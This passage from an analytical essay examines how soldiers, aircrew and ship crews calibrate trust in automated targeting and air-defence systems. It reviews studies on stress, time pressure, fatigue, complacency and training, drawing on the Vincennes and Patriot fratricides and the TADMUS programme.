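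A pilot study by Mezzacappa and colleagues came closest to addressing the problem of peace and war. They asked ten soldiers what confidence they would require under "weapons tight" orders and under the looser "weapons free". If soldiers lower their threshold when the orders loosen, they are already adjusting their trust to the situation, as supporters of variable authority would like. The researchers do not report the two sets of answers separately, and ten people would be too few to settle the matter anyway.

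### Measuring trust as soldiers use the machine

The same laboratory also tried to watch trust develop. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues gathered data from 114 soldiers at six events. Ten experienced soldiers watched live demonstrations of four drones, took some of the equipment apart and heard explanations of its failures. Another 26 used an armed drone and a four-legged armed robot in a virtual environment, where the researchers measured how much they relied on each.

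The study with the most promising design followed 11 members of a platoon through an exercise with an armed drone. They filled in questionnaires before and after training, after missions with their platoon and after missions with the larger company. Unlike a single survey, repeated measurements can show whether trust grows with use or collapses after a failure. The researchers were still analysing the data when they described the project.

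A live-fire trial deliberately gave three groups of soldiers drones that performed with different levels of success, which could have shown whether trust follows performance. The trial stopped when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it finished a round of practice. Given these failures, any doubts the soldiers had about the machines after the trial were probably justified.

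The questionnaire was also a problem, because the answers did not group together as they should if every question measured trust. Some questions seemed to measure whether the machine followed the plan, others whether it was dangerous or how it compared with a soldier. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, and blamed some confusing questions.

Any percentage from these events is very uncertain because so few people took part. If half of the ten soldiers at the drone demonstration had said they trusted the machine, the true share among similar soldiers could plausibly have been anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. If half of the 26 people in the virtual trial had said so, the range would be 30 to 70 percent.

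### Aircrew

Fighter pilots already let a machine take over in an emergency. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground and flies it clear.

A pilot could reasonably accept this system and still refuse to let a weapon fire by itself. An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, while a missed one kills the pilot. If an unwanted manoeuvre were a thousandth as bad as a crash, then under the firing rule the system should take over whenever the chance of a crash was above about one in a thousand. With a weapon, the false alarm is often the worse error, because it can kill someone. Pilots' acceptance of the collision system therefore supports narrow automatic defences, where delay is fatal and mistakes do little harm, more than it supports automatic fire in crowded airspace.

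A dogfight is a harder test, since the machine has to keep making decisions against an opponent who is trying to outwit it. Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, set out to measure how far pilots trust AI in a dogfight, and Balis and O'Neill say it was looking for objective measures. Such measures could avoid the weaknesses of the soldiers' questionnaire, but researchers would need to check them against what pilots do. A pilot who keeps glancing at the AI's display may distrust it, or may be curious about an unfamiliar machine.

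### From peacetime answers to combat

The controllers' survey offers a rough test of whether stated preferences predict behaviour in war. Almost 90 percent preferred a piloted aircraft when friendly troops were close, yet within about two years controllers were regularly asking Reaper crews to fire near friendly troops. A forecast of how often they would do so, based on the survey, would probably have been too low. The drones, their crews and the kind of fighting had all changed by then, and controllers in battle can use only the aircraft that are overhead. Surveys about AI are likely to become outdated at least as quickly.

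Combat use is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some Ukrainian drones can steer themselves to a target in the last part of the flight, after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A crew that switches this function on may trust it, or may just know that the drone will otherwise miss. To find out which, researchers would need records of whether crews use the function when the link is working and they could steer the drone themselves.

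Peacetime surveys are better at showing what people will object to. In separate surveys, officers and soldiers were more comfortable with AI that finds targets than with AI that attacks them, and they wanted a person to be able to control it. A force that introduced automatic fire without an obvious way to stop it should expect resistance, and some crews may quietly work around the system.

Hands-on experience probably makes people more willing to use a machine. A researcher working with the U.S. Marine Corps concluded that Marines who helped develop an uncrewed system from the start would trust it more in real operations. But people who are willing to use a machine may still trust it more or less than its reliability justifies. The soldiers whom Mezzacappa and colleagues questioned valued direct experience more than other people's reports, but no soldier's own experience is long enough to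 reveal rare errors. If a machine mislabels one friendly contact in 1,000, a soldier who watches it classify 100 friendly contacts has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. The soldiers also asked for results from independent tests, which can measure rare errors much better because they can cover many thousands of contacts.

Small trials can reveal common faults, such as drones that break and controls that crews avoid. They are much weaker evidence of how a crew will behave when its life depends on the machine. At Fort Carson, soldiers did by hand what the robots could have done for them, but they were not under fire. In danger, they might have given the robots even less to do, or handed over everything they could.

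## Do peacetime habits hold under combat stress?

The dispute over doctrine rests partly on conflicting guesses about how haste and fear affect a crew. Montgomery expects a crew's peacetime caution to persist in battle, while supporters of operator approval expect stress to make the crew rely more on the machine.

A third possibility is that people under stress cling to whatever they believed first, whether it came from a screen, a colleague or their own eyes. The Vincennes crew, which decided early that it was tracking an F-14, seems to be an example.

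| What stress makes operators do | A crew that trained to check the machine | A crew that trained to trust the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lean on the machine | Starts accepting its labels | Keeps accepting its labels |
| Hold to a first impression | Keeps the view it formed first, right or wrong | Usually keeps the machine's label, because it saw that first |
| Fall back on drill | Keeps checking, perhaps for too long | Keeps accepting its labels |

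The Patriot crews of 2003 belong in the right-hand column. They had learned to trust the machine and did so in battle, which fits all three predictions, so their case cannot show which is correct. Crews that had trained to check the machine and then came under attack would be a much better test.

Combat also puts a crew under time pressure, a heavy workload, the risk of death and often a lack of sleep, all at once. Researchers have studied these pressures separately, and the pressures do not all affect reliance in the same way.

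### How stress affects attention and judgement

The body responds to danger through two systems. One releases adrenaline within seconds, and the other raises the hormone cortisol over many minutes. Van Herk, Schilder and colleagues (2024) review research on both in *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making* and conclude that acute stress impairs the mental processes people need to make decisions.

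McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, explain that stress weakens the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that combines information and directs attention. In one experiment they cite, people who had taken a drug form of cortisol did worse on problems that reward careful analysis over intuition. Stress can also make it harder to learn from feedback, so an operator might keep relying on a machine after it has begun to fail.

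All of this suggests that people think less carefully under stress, but it doesn't show whether their quick answer will be the machine's label or their own hunch. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which covers AI in emergency medical services, lists effects of stress that could favour either. Stressed people may reject correct solutions, decide late or rely too heavily on rules of thumb. They also pay less attention to context and find it harder to change their minds.

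Warnings add to the problem by changing what a crew expects to see. A warning can be a good reason to require less evidence. Under the firing rule, if the share of hostile contacts really has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a crew needs about 100 times less evidence to fire. But if the warning is wrong, the crew will act on evidence that is about 100 times too weak. The Vincennes had received warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend. Patriot crews in Iraq were expecting chemical attacks on the advancing troops, and Konaev and colleagues think this added to the pressure that leads to uncritical trust.

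### Too little time

The evidence that operators rely on the machine is strongest when time is short. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid. This improved the combined performance of person and machine when the aid was highly reliable, and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

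In related work, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, a case of algorithm aversion, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it did.

Relying more on a machine when rushed can be good judgement, because hurrying may make the operator less accurate without affecting the machine. Suppose an operator is right 80 percent of the time when unhurried and 65 percent when hurried, while the machine is right 75 percent of the time in both cases. If their mistakes are unrelated and friends and enemies are equally common, the machine is right in about 43 percent of its disagreements with the unhurried operator, who should usually ignore it. It is right in about 62 percent of its disagreements with the hurried operator, who should usually follow it.

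Time pressure can have only a modest effect on how much people rely on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the average weight they gave to an AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Those who were more confident in their own ability tended to rely on the AI slightly less.

Other research seems to contradict this. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time.

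The likely explanation is that the effect of time pressure depends on when it occurs. According to *From 911 to Hospital*, people rely on an AI more if they have had little time to look at the problem before seeing its suggestion. If they have enough time after seeing it, they can evaluate it better and are less likely to follow it blindly. Someone who sees the machine's answer first and then has to hurry will probably accept it, while someone who has already reached their own answer will probably keep it, because changing one's mind also takes time. Relying on the machine and holding to a first impression could then both reflect a tendency to stay with whichever answer came first.

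If so, the layout of the console may matter as much as the crew's attitude. A Patriot operator in automatic identification mode sees a label almost as soon as the track appears, so an operator in a hurry tends to accept the machine's judgement. A ship's crew that hears a lookout's report or a radio warning before anyone studies the display may form its own view first, and in a hurry would keep that view even when correct data contradicted it. The officer on the Vincennes who "reacted to people" did so with correct data in front of him.

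*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, with about the same accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. This gives designers of missile defence systems a reason to show the machine's answer first, but the crew would then see a wrong label before anything that could contradict it.

### Too much work and too little sleep

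Busy operators do not always use a machine's help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, five minutes to match cruise missiles with missions. They could build the plan by hand or use software that produced a workable but usually imperfect one. In the harder version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan.

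The odds of using the software more were about twice as high in the harder version (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Boussemart and colleagues attribute this to time pressure. But the participants also had a second plan to make, which gave them another reason to use the software, so the result does not clearly show that time pressure made them more willing to rely on it for any given plan.

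Several participants realised afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some had refused to use it at all because they expected to do better by hand, and they seemed to suffer most from the new orders. An experienced Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the software's plan as good enough and changed strategy little under pressure. The participant with the best score in the harder version took the automated plan and adjusted the assignment of a pair of missiles.

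These remarks come from a few people, but they fit the prediction that pressure exposes existing habits. Boussemart and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people under time pressure stuck to one familiar way of solving a problem, even when a better one was available. An operator who has never needed automatic fire in peacetime may not think of using it when it would help most.

Tiredness can make people check a machine more. Engineering students in Berlin ran a simulated life-support system once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. An automated assistant diagnosed faults in the system. At night the students spent longer verifying the diagnoses, about 23 seconds compared with 20 by day, and looked at more of the readings they needed. Seven of the 16 students who received the assistant's first wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who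 received it at night.

The tired students seem to have known they were tired and to have compensated for it, but doing so slowed their responses to a secondary task. Those with the most helpful assistant also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working by hand.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the time of day from that of lack of sleep by testing people at 5 am and 5 pm. The 5 am group again monitored the life-support system more. On a different test with four simultaneous tasks, people noticed a red warning light 64 percent of the time at 5 am and 85 percent at 5 pm. This difference appeared only when one of the other tasks was difficult.

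Tired operators in a warship's combat centre might likewise examine the track in front of them carefully and miss a second one. The students, however, had tasks that lasted minutes, and a master alarm alerted them to faults. Checking did not put their lives at risk, and one sleepless night is milder than a month of broken sleep in the Red Sea.

### Fear without a deadline

McGuire and Bernkopf ran the most relevant experiment on fear, or something close to it. They tested 80 participants at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory method that causes stress through the threat of being judged and a lack of control. The other half did a harmless version. Cortisol and anxiety rose only in the first group.

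Everyone then did a pattern-learning task with two AI partners. The researchers told them that both partners were right about 90 percent of the time, but one was actually right only 60 percent of the time. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The researchers added no time pressure, so any difference between the groups should have come from stress.

Stress had no significant overall effect on how often participants switched to the AI's answer. They relied more on the better AI with or without stress. But stressed participants reported more trust in both AIs. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that stress makes people rely more on machines, even though their behaviour had not clearly changed.

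The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Stress reduced reliance on the better AI among men who did not know they were earning 40 cents for each correct answer, but not among those who knew. This finding comes from one subgroup among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a strong reason to succeed, which a crew under attack has, can offset some of the harm that stress does.

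McGuire and Bernkopf also found that people took longer to go against an AI partner than to agree with it, especially the reliable one. This could help explain why haste increases reliance even if fear does not. If overruling the machine takes longer than agreeing with it, a deadline will cut off some overrulings first.

The timing of the stress limits what the experiment can show about a surprise attack. Cortisol takes many minutes to build up, while a supersonic missile that appears at the radar horizon arrives in under half a minute. The participants were more like a crew several hours into a battle, or one warned of an attack and waiting for it, than a crew facing the first missile of a war.

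Attempts to produce specific emotions have found little effect on trust. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, tried to make people feel happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear before they used an automated aid for screening X-ray images. This worked for some emotions, but the emotions had no significant relationship with people's trust in the aid or reliance on it. A person's general tendency to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust. The participants were in a laboratory and, unlike operators in combat, faced no danger.

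The most dramatic evidence that people rely on machines in an emergency comes from a simulated fire. In a 2016 study partly funded by the US Air Force, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a room. It guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and artificial smoke, with the robot there to lead the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it perform badly.

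Even with so few people, a result of 26 out of 26 implies, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 87 percent of similar people would do the same. For those who had seen the robot fail, 13 out of 13 implies at least 75 percent. It is less clear whether the emergency caused this behaviour. CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in the team's simulations without an emergency, but those were separate tests without a matched group in the same building.

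The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have guessed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Students may also be unusually trusting of technology. People stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some went towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

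Drivers in a simulator reacted in the opposite way. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people ride in a self-driving car that let them watch videos, first in sunshine and then in heavy rain with half of their promised payment apparently at stake. In the riskier drive, their trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. They took over the controls 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27 percent of the time looking at the videos, down from 42 percent.

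Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond sensibly to risk. But in the rain the car also swerved towards the lane marking four times, which gave drivers evidence that it was driving worse. They might have taken over just as often if it had swerved in sunshine. Every driver also had the safe drive first, although Ebinger and colleagues reasonably argue that familiarity would have raised trust in the second drive.

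The results from the fire and the rain are easier to reconcile if people react mainly to faults they can see at the time. The car swerved during the dangerous drive, while most of the robot's faults came before the fire alarm. In another of Ebinger's drives, trust fell by about a third after the car swerved into the next lane, but recovered fully once the car drove properly again. A crew might know from training that its machine mislabels aircraft and still accept a label in battle because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

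### What quiet watches teach

Crews form habits during the uneventful months before an attack. Konaev and colleagues cite several studies that found what researchers call complacency in skilled pilots and air traffic controllers. After experience with very reliable automation, these operators were worse at noticing malfunctions when the automation was in control than when they were doing the job by hand.

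In a 1993 flight simulator study, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. People whose automation was equally reliable throughout missed many more of its failures than those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. They therefore missed failures less because they had lost the ability to catch them than because they chose, perhaps reasonably, to focus elsewhere.

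Complacency can develop quickly. In Clegg and colleagues' experiment, people knew that the automated assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its diagnoses. When its advice was correct, 89 percent of their repairs were right, but only 17 percent were right the first time it gave a wrong diagnosis. Later, working without the assistant, they got 66 percent right. They had gained some practice by then, but wrong advice still seems to have been much worse than no advice.

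Two machines with the same accuracy can produce different habits in their operators, depending on the kind of error each tends to make. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared two monitors that were each right 60 percent of the time. One tended to give false alerts, and the other tended to miss faults. The results fitted a model in which false alerts make people slower to respond to the next alert, while misses make them keep watching the raw readings themselves.

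One machine can also produce both habits in the same crew. Suppose a ship meets 200 contacts a day on a 180-day peacetime deployment, none of them hostile, and its system wrongly labels one in 1,000 as a threat. Over the deployment it will label 36,000 contacts and raise 36 false alarms, about one every five days. The crew will have seen the system label 99.9 percent of contacts correctly, but every alarm it raised will have been false.

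| What the crew sees in peacetime | What it learns to do | What can go wrong in war |
|---|---|---|
| 35,964 harmless contacts with the right label | Stop checking contacts that the machine calls harmless | It overlooks an attacker that the machine has missed |
| 36 alarms, all false | Doubt or dismiss alarms | It loses seconds on a real missile |

Both habits make the crew slower to fire. This supports Montgomery's fear of hesitation, but for a different reason from the one in the thesis. The crew hesitates because its experience, though accurate for peacetime, is useless for war. If it estimated the chance that the next alarm was real by counting past cases, adding one imaginary real alarm and one imaginary false one to avoid certainty, it would get about 3 percent. In the invented raid of 90 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, the correct figure was over 99 percent. A crew that learned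 only by counting would need 36 real alarms in a row before it thought the next was as likely to be real as false.

Real crews do more than count past events. A report that another ship is under fire can change their expectations at once, which is why warnings are valuable as well as dangerous. But peacetime patrols cannot show how often the machine misses missiles, because a crew that never meets a missile cannot tell a system that catches 99 percent of them from one that catches half.

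The kinds of aircraft and missiles a crew drills with matter for the same reason. Patriot crews had drilled mainly against ballistic missiles before they had to operate among many friendly aircraft. An Aegis crew that has spent six months watching airliners has had nearly the opposite preparation.

### Whether the habits survive the first attack

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports the closest experiment on whether such habits carry over. In it, 72 students at New Mexico State University looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Some worked under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither and some in only one. Those who had been under pressure in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it, and performed just as well.

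So people can keep using a machine in the same way after conditions change. But these participants learned the habit under pressure and carried it into calmer conditions, while a crew going to war moves from calm to pressure. Their habit also still made sense, since following an aid that is right 95 percent of the time was a good idea in both sessions. A crew that had learned in peacetime to doubt alarms would go to war with a lesson that was no longer true.

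Konaev and colleagues report that training sometimes reduces complacency, because users learn how reliable the system normally is, and sometimes increases it, because they get used to the system and stop noticing what it does. We therefore can't tell whether a crew has become more or less complacent just from knowing that it has trained with a machine for years.

Much of the military research that sounds relevant does not test whether peacetime habits hold in combat. Some of it concerns identification friend or foe (IFF) devices for ground troops, which query a possible target by microwave or laser. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet (2001) examined reliance on an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time, and Bryant and Smith (2011) ran two experiments on IFF devices for Canada's defence research agency. Such work can help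 establish how a machine's accuracy affects reliance on it, but it is poor evidence of how a threat to the user's life would affect that reliance.

Comparisons between military and civilian groups are also hard to interpret. *Leading the Convoy* compares how 29 members of special operations forces and 126 students respond when a human adviser and an automated one disagree. The military group averaged 38 years old and the students 19, so even a large difference in their responses might reflect age more than combat experience.

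None of these researchers followed the same operators from training into a deployment or a battle, and there may be no public study that does. A navy could do one by counting how often each operator opened the altitude or IFF data before accepting a label, both in the last exercise before a deployment and in the first real engagements. If operators checked much less often in combat for similar contacts with similar warning times, fear or workload would be a likely cause. If they checked just as often even as the missiles got closer, that would strongly support Montgomery's argument.

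The claim that peacetime supervision clashes with wartime reliance is plausible but not yet proven. There is fairly good evidence that hurried people rely more on a machine when its answer reaches them first. This somewhat eases the concern that a cautious crew will freeze, but it also suggests that a last-second approval may not catch a wrong label. The evidence that physical fear has the same effect comes largely from a staged fire, and the one experiment with a mostly military group under stress found no overall change in reliance.

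Montgomery's worry is most convincing for the first alarm of a war, before the crew has any reason to think it differs from the previous 36. But most of the Carney's 51 engagements came after the crew knew the missiles were real.

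## Training and testing operators for both settings

All three views of doctrine depend on having operators who rely on the machine about as much as its accuracy justifies. A force can find out whether it has such operators before the first real alarm by testing them in a simulator and recording separately how often they accept the machine's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong.

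Suppose an operator has to judge whether each of 100 contacts is hostile after seeing a machine's yes-or-no answer. The operator accepts 90 percent of the machine's correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. In clear conditions, the machine is right about 90 contacts. The operator accepts 81 of those answers, wrongly overrules 9, and corrects 4 of the machine's 10 mistakes. Together they get 85 right, 5 fewer than the machine alone. Then an enemy jams the radar, and the machine is right about only 60 contacts. The operator accepts 54 of those answers and corrects 16 of the 40 mistakes, so together they get 70 right, 10 more than the machine alone.

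The operator's habit is the same both times, but it does harm in one setting and good in the other. If the machine is right a share r of the time, and the operator accepts a share a of its correct advice and a share w of its wrong advice, the pair's score is

ra + (1 − r)(1 − w)

The operator improves on the machine only by correcting more wrong answers than he or she spoils right ones:

(1 − r)(1 − w) > r(1 − a)

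For this operator, the two sides are equal when the machine is right 80 percent of the time. The operator is right in 4 of the 13 cases where they overrule the machine in clear conditions, and in 16 of 22 under jamming. The same feeling of doubt is therefore worth acting on under jamming but not in clear conditions.

Testers who counted only how often the operator agreed with the machine would miss most of this, because that figure falls only from 87 percent to 78. They would also need many machine errors. In 100 contacts in clear conditions the machine makes only 10 mistakes, and an operator who accepts 6 of them could have a true rate of accepting mistakes between 26 and 88 percent. If the operator accepted the same share of 100 mistakes, the range would narrow to between 50 and 70 percent. A machine that errs once in 1,000 contacts would take 100,000 contacts to make that many mistakes,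 so testers would have to plant them. They would also need separate scores for hostile and friendly contacts, because a wrong shot and a missed missile count equally in a simple total.

### The Navy's programme after the Vincennes

A congressional investigation of the Vincennes shootdown suggested that stress may have contributed to it. In response, the Office of Naval Research ran a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) for about nine years. The programme tried to improve decisions in a ship's combat centre through training and better displays.

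Part of the training came in three phases, which Driskell and Johnston set out in *Stress Exposure Training*. Instructors first tell trainees how stress will feel, what is likely to happen and what they can do about it. Trainees then learn particular skills, such as returning their attention to the task after a distraction. Finally, they practise under pressure that the instructors raise in steps, because too much stress too early interferes with learning. In one experiment, people who received information like that given in the first phase before a stressful decision task were less anxious and made fewer errors than people who did not.

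Ordinary drill may not be enough to prepare operators for war. Driskell and Johnston cite a 1984 study by Zakay and Wooler in which practice in calm conditions improved people's decisions in calm conditions but not under time pressure. In a later experiment, people who had trained under noise kept the benefit under time pressure, and those who had trained under time pressure kept it under noise. A crew may therefore not need to rehearse every kind of pressure it could meet. But noise and deadlines in a laboratory are very different from incoming missiles, and trainees generally know that they are safe.

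*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display designed around the mistakes that experienced officers made on existing equipment. Officers confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later. The last two mistakes closely resemble what happened on the Vincennes. The display plotted each contact's height and distance over time, so that officers didn't have to remember them. It also listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment of the contact, but the designers deliberately left the decisions to people.

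Eight teams of experienced officers each ran two peacekeeping scenarios with the new display and two without it. With the display, they picked out significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time and spent less time asking each other for basic data. This is good evidence that a display can speed up recognition of a threat, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent mistaken shots at airliners. The officers thought the list of evidence would help prevent mistaken shots, but the experiment did not count them.

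The programme's last experiment combined training with displays. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, report on 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams used a standard simulator. The other eight also received training, and their two senior members had the new display. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe the plan for the experiment in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. The full TADMUS training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, but the researchers cut it to five and a half by concentrating on decision-making and teamwork. They left out stress management, so the experiment did not test that part of the training, even though the programme was about stress.

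The trained teams were better at exchanging information, communicating and leading. Their advantage in supporting one another was smaller and could have been due to chance (p < 0.09). That is unfortunate, because mutual support is probably the skill closest to the "forceful backup" that the Gettysburg's crew lacked.

Johnston and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score, which rises when a team performs better and falls when its members report a heavier workload. The average score is zero. The two senior officers scored 0.20 with the display and training and −0.32 without them, while the other four members of the team showed no gain. The biggest difference was in actions that were correct but late, which they take as a sign that trained teams deliberated more. More deliberation would be welcome on a patrol among ambiguous aircraft, but a correct action that comes late may be useless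 against a supersonic missile.

The researchers could not assign teams at random, and the trained teams took part for two days instead of one. Because those teams had both the training and the display, the scores do not show which of the two helped. They also do not show how often an officer accepted a wrong label from the machine, which is the number most needed for writing doctrine.

Some of this work reached serving units. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced shipboard trainer that they built on the programme's findings. Johnston and Patton, in *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, studied Army squads during three days of stress exposure training and found signs that the soldiers' anxiety and hostility eased after the scenarios. That recovery does not establish that they would make better decisions in battle. The Gettysburg's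 failures in training and teamwork, 36 years after the Vincennes, suggest that whatever the fleet learned from TADMUS had not reached every crew.

### What the Army changed on Patriot, and what lasted

Hawley's team spent five years helping the Army act on its study of the 2003 shootdowns. He describes the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

The clearest change was to the controls. The Army added a feature named Weapon Safe in place of the launcher standby, which had failed to protect the Navy F/A-18. Weapon Safe prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents, so an officer can ready the launchers without also ordering them to fire. It would probably not have saved the British Tornado, because the Patriot crew seems to have consented to that engagement.

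Training was harder to change. Crews who came to an advanced facility to practise with the whole chain of command often needed remedial lessons first. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School therefore built a demonstration course in which expert operators taught and trainees repeatedly practised to correct specific weaknesses. They tried it on soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Hawley reports good results but gives no figures.

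The Army then allowed units to buy the training equipment, but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Operators need several years of full-time work to become competent on Patriot, according to Armed Forces Journal, but the Army kept moving most of them to other jobs sooner. The article mentions no new examination that a crew had to pass before operating the weapon. After a later trial, the Pentagon's director of testing found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

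Hawley was judging what became of his own recommendations, so he may have been harder on the Army than an outsider would be. But the testing director, who had no such stake, reached a similar view. Researchers also kept working on the problem, and *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a later desktop course that gives less experienced crew members practice with complex firing decisions. In 2017 Hawley still thought the Army had not fully understood how Patriot's crowded airspace differed from the conditions engineers had designed its automatic mode for.

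He also pointed out that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement without taking it over. Training cannot correct this, because even an operator with perfectly calibrated trust needs a control that allows partial reliance.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Warning operators that a machine makes mistakes does not seem to be enough. Participants in Clegg's life-support experiment were warned and still did badly the first time their assistant was wrong. An obvious remedy is to let trainees experience such failures in a simulator, but there is little direct evidence that this works for weapons crews.

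The Army's armaments researchers have come close to testing how exposure to human and machine errors affects soldiers. Mezzacappa and colleagues built errors that soldiers and machines had made in earlier exercises into their virtual trial of an armed drone and a robot. Comparing soldiers who had met those errors with soldiers who had not would be valuable, but the team's 2025 account does not report such a comparison.

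Too many planted failures could also do harm. Suppose instructors train a crew on a simulator that is wrong 40 times in 100, but the machine on its ship is wrong only 10 times in 100. Overruling the simulator would be a useful habit in training, but the crew would lose five points in every 100 by doing the same on the ship. Instructors could vary the error rate between sessions and show crews the results afterwards, so that crews learn when to doubt the machine as well as how.

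Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, propose that forces monitor operators continuously, as they already do with aircrew, and teach them about their own tendencies as well as the machine's limits. One such tendency is taking more risks when equipment feels safer. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, went faster and followed other cars more closely. A Patriot crew with Weapon Safe might check tracks less carefully, knowing that nothing will fire without consent. Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving officers, give reasons for their proposals but report no trials of them.

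### Stated reliability and explanations

A machine could help operators by showing how likely it is to be right. The operator in the example would then accept everything in clear conditions, scoring 90, and go back to checking under jamming, scoring 70. But the displayed probability has to change with the conditions. If it stayed at 90 percent after jamming had cut the true rate to 60, an operator who believed it would score 60 instead of the 70 they would have scored by checking.

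Some evidence suggests that training makes people use such information. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports that the West Point cadets paid more attention than civilians did to the tool's indications of confidence. These indications were probably the descriptions of the adviser as well tested or still in testing, which are much cruder than a percentage that changes from one contact to the next. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces.

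People can sometimes tell that a figure they are given for an AI's performance is false. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants did, but they had many rounds in which to learn that one AI partner was worse than the researchers had said. An air-defence crew may get no feedback until after it has fired.

Explanations have a similar weakness. The TADMUS list of evidence for and against each assessment is sensible because it shows an officer what does not fit. Officers rated it highly for ambiguous contacts when they had time to read it, but they looked more often at displays they could take in at a glance.

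Research cited in the West Point study found that a poor explanation can also increase misplaced trust. In the Tornado case, for example, the Patriot crew might have read on a display that the contact was flying like a radar-homing missile and had given no IFF reply. Both statements would have described the machine's reasoning accurately while encouraging the crew to fire at a friendly jet. An explanation helps only if it gives the operator something to check that does not depend on the same faulty data.

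More information can also make the important part harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed measurements, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then put the aircraft into a stall. The computer warned them of the stall, but it also produced so many other alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening. Explanations for a crew with ten seconds to respond would have to be very short, and crews would need to practise using them in that time.

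### Requalification after software changes

A software update can suddenly make a well-trained operator badly calibrated, even if it improves the machine. Suppose an update raises the machine's accuracy from 70 percent to 90. With the old version, the operator and machine together scored 75 percent, five points better than the machine alone. With the new version, they score 85 percent, which is 10 points better than before but five points worse than the machine alone.

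The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when users do not learn about a change. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and had not explained it well to pilots. Investigators found that pilots did not respond to the software as Boeing had assumed. According to Christianson and colleagues, Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like an older 737 partly to avoid the cost of retraining pilots.

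The other case is Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, over worries that drivers were misusing its driver-assistance system. The company sent out new software with more alerts. Drivers got a written summary, which they could ignore, but no training or test. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations should set and maintain standards for how well users understand a system.

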